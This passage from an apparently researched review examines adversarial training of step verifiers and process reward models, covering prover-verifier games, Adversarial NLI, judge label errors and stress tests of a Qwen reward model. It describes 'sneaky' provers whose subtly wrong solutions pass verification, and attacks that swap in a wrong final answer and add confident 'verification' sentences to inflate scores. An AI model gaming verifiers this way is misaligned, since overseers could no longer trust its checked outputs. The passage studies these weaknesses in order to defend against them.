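Kirchner and colleagues used a different reward, which put correctness before convincingness, and saw something closer to cycling. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the trend reversed only from round 5. They suggest that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could separate right from wrong solutions by style without learning anything about correctness. If so, the loop created a new shortcut, as SNLI's instructions did.

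### Rejecting too much

A verifier trained on many plausible invalid steps may start to reject plausible valid ones too. Nie, Williams and colleagues guarded against this by also collecting conclusions that follow but that the classifier rejects, and RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI did not fall. Kirchner's verifiers were trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and they got better at picking out the correct solutions in a balanced set.

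These checks are weaker evidence than they seem for a verifier that filters steps. Kirchner's verifier learned only to rank solutions to the same problem, so its scores do not provide an acceptance threshold. SNLI and MultiNLI contain few of the kinds of valid steps that proofs need, such as narrowing a rule to a single case, so a verifier could start rejecting these steps without losing accuracy on either dataset. A better test would measure recall separately for each kind of valid step.

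The loop can also make the prover more cautious. Kirchner's helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds but stayed less accurate than a prover trained only for correct answers. By the end, people could hardly follow the solutions of the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call the accuracy gap a "legibility tax". Some of the gap is acceptable, since a proof that nobody can check is of little use. Some of it may come from good solutions that the small verifier could not check.

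### When the judge is wrong

Label errors do more damage as the loop succeeds, because fewer of the steps that the verifier accepts are invalid. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted steps are invalid, and the judge mislabels a tenth of all steps. It correctly flags 45 of the 50 but also flags 95 of the 950 valid steps, so about two-thirds of the new "invalid" examples are valid. If a second judge with independent errors has to agree, about 50 flagged steps remain, and only about a fifth of them are valid. But judges rarely err independently, and two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

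In round 1 of Adversarial NLI, other people confirmed 62 percent of the examples that seemed to fool the classifier, and in rounds 2 and 3 they confirmed about half. In some of the others, the classifier was right and the writer was wrong. The confirmed examples were much more useful for training than the unconfirmed ones, which were nearly worthless in later rounds. Wallace and colleagues kept a conclusion only if all three checkers, or four out of five after a disagreement, agreed on its label. This removed 30 percent of the conclusions that workers wrote without a classifier and 37 percent of those they wrote to fool the updated one.

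Training the prover makes the judge's task harder. In Kirchner's experiment, the sneaky prover made many obvious mistakes in the early rounds. By the later rounds, its wrong solutions were mostly sound, with an error in only one place. People given 45 seconds per solution caught fewer of these, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

Even mathematicians' labels can be wrong. Juneja and colleagues discuss a solution that applies a theorem about alternating series to

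Σ (−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n,

where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. They rightly object that the signs don't alternate from term to term, but they add that the series converges conditionally. In fact, it does not converge. The signs come in runs, each run adds up to about 2 in size, and the total keeps swinging by that amount. An example with a label like this would teach a verifier to accept a false conclusion.

If the judge consistently accepts one kind of invalid step, more rounds of retraining will not fix this. The verifier learns the judge's verdicts, and the prover learns to produce steps that still pass, which are increasingly the invalid steps that the judge accepts.

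### Passing the attacks seen so far

A verifier that rejects every failure in its training data may still accept others. Some developers would respond by collecting many kinds of failures. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, examine what developers can certify with such a collection. They sort attacks into 25 cells, by five kinds of edit and five sizes, and keep the worst failure found in each. They measure severity by how much the score rises when an edit turns a correct solution into a wrong one.

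The share of repaired cells provably limits the average severity but not the worst severity. Suppose 24 of the 25 cells have a severity of at most 0.02 and the last one is still at 0.29. The average is at most about 0.03, but a prover trained against this checker would shift to exploiting the last cell, so the repair might only delay the exploitation. In a simulation with 576 cells, 96 percent coverage left the worst remaining failure at 62 percent of the original maximum.

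A limit on the worst case needs more information:

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r.

Here ε is the highest severity left among the tested attacks, r is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and L is how fast severity can change with distance. For text, nobody knows how to measure r or L reliably. Changing "if" to "only if" adds one word but can make a valid step invalid, so a distance that counts shared words would be nearly useless.

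Shihab and Afrin also repaired an actual model, the Qwen process reward model, scoring each solution by the average of its step scores. All the successful attacks replaced the final answer with a wrong one and then added confident "verification" sentences. After brief training on examples from 53 problems, new attacks worked on 2 to 4 of 54 other problems, down from 8. The largest gain from an attack fell from 0.33 to between 0.18 and 0.21, which is still more than half its original size.

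Retraining on randomly chosen attacks repaired the model as well as retraining on the carefully varied collection did. This isn't surprising, since all the successful attacks belong to one family, and the experiment can't show whether the repair also works against other families.

After the repair, their model ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more reliably, but its scores became worse as probabilities. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a score and the true outcome of 0 or 1, rose from 0.34 to as much as 0.39. Always answering 0.5 would give a better score, 0.25. Anyone who uses such a model as a filter would have to set a new threshold after each round.

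Kirchner's results with fresh attackers are more encouraging, because the verifier resisted attackers trained with rewards it had not encountered in its own training. But these attackers came from the same model family and worked on the same kind of problem. Juneja's reward model accepted steps that apply a theorem without checking its conditions, including the step about alternating series, and this weakness matters more for proofs. Its developers suspect that it had little chance to learn to catch this error because the generator rarely produced it. An entailment classifier has a very similar weakness if it accepts the conclusion of an "if" sentence when the condition has not been established.

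### Steps without an answer to check

The trained-opponent studies all concern mathematics, where a program can easily supply labels. Kirchner and colleagues compared final answers with known ones. Juneja and colleagues compared each altered step with the human original, checking, for example, whether the formulas were equivalent and the units matched. A step in ordinary language usually has no formula to compare, and it may differ from the original yet be just as valid.

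Final answers are also poor labels for steps. In another of Juneja's examples, a solution derives a true inequality by applying a theorem outside the range where it holds. A judge that looked only at the result would label the solution correct. In ordinary-language reasoning, too, Llama 2 often reached the right answers to its puzzles through invalid steps.

Only the two entailment studies used ordinary language, and both relied on people for the labels, which is slow. Adversarial NLI needed almost five minutes of work per confirmed example, or about 79 hours for a thousand. People checking a prover's steps would not have to invent them, but they would have to apply a stricter standard than "definitely correct" given a passage. Weir and colleagues' annotators disagreed even when they had detailed written conditions.

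A logic solver could label the steps that translate cleanly into formulas, and people could label the rest. But the labels would then be most reliable for steps with an explicit "if", "every" or "not", and least reliable for steps that depend on what words mean. A prover could learn to avoid the kinds of sentences the solver can check. To notice this, a developer would have to track the share of steps that fail to translate and have people label a random sample of them in every round.
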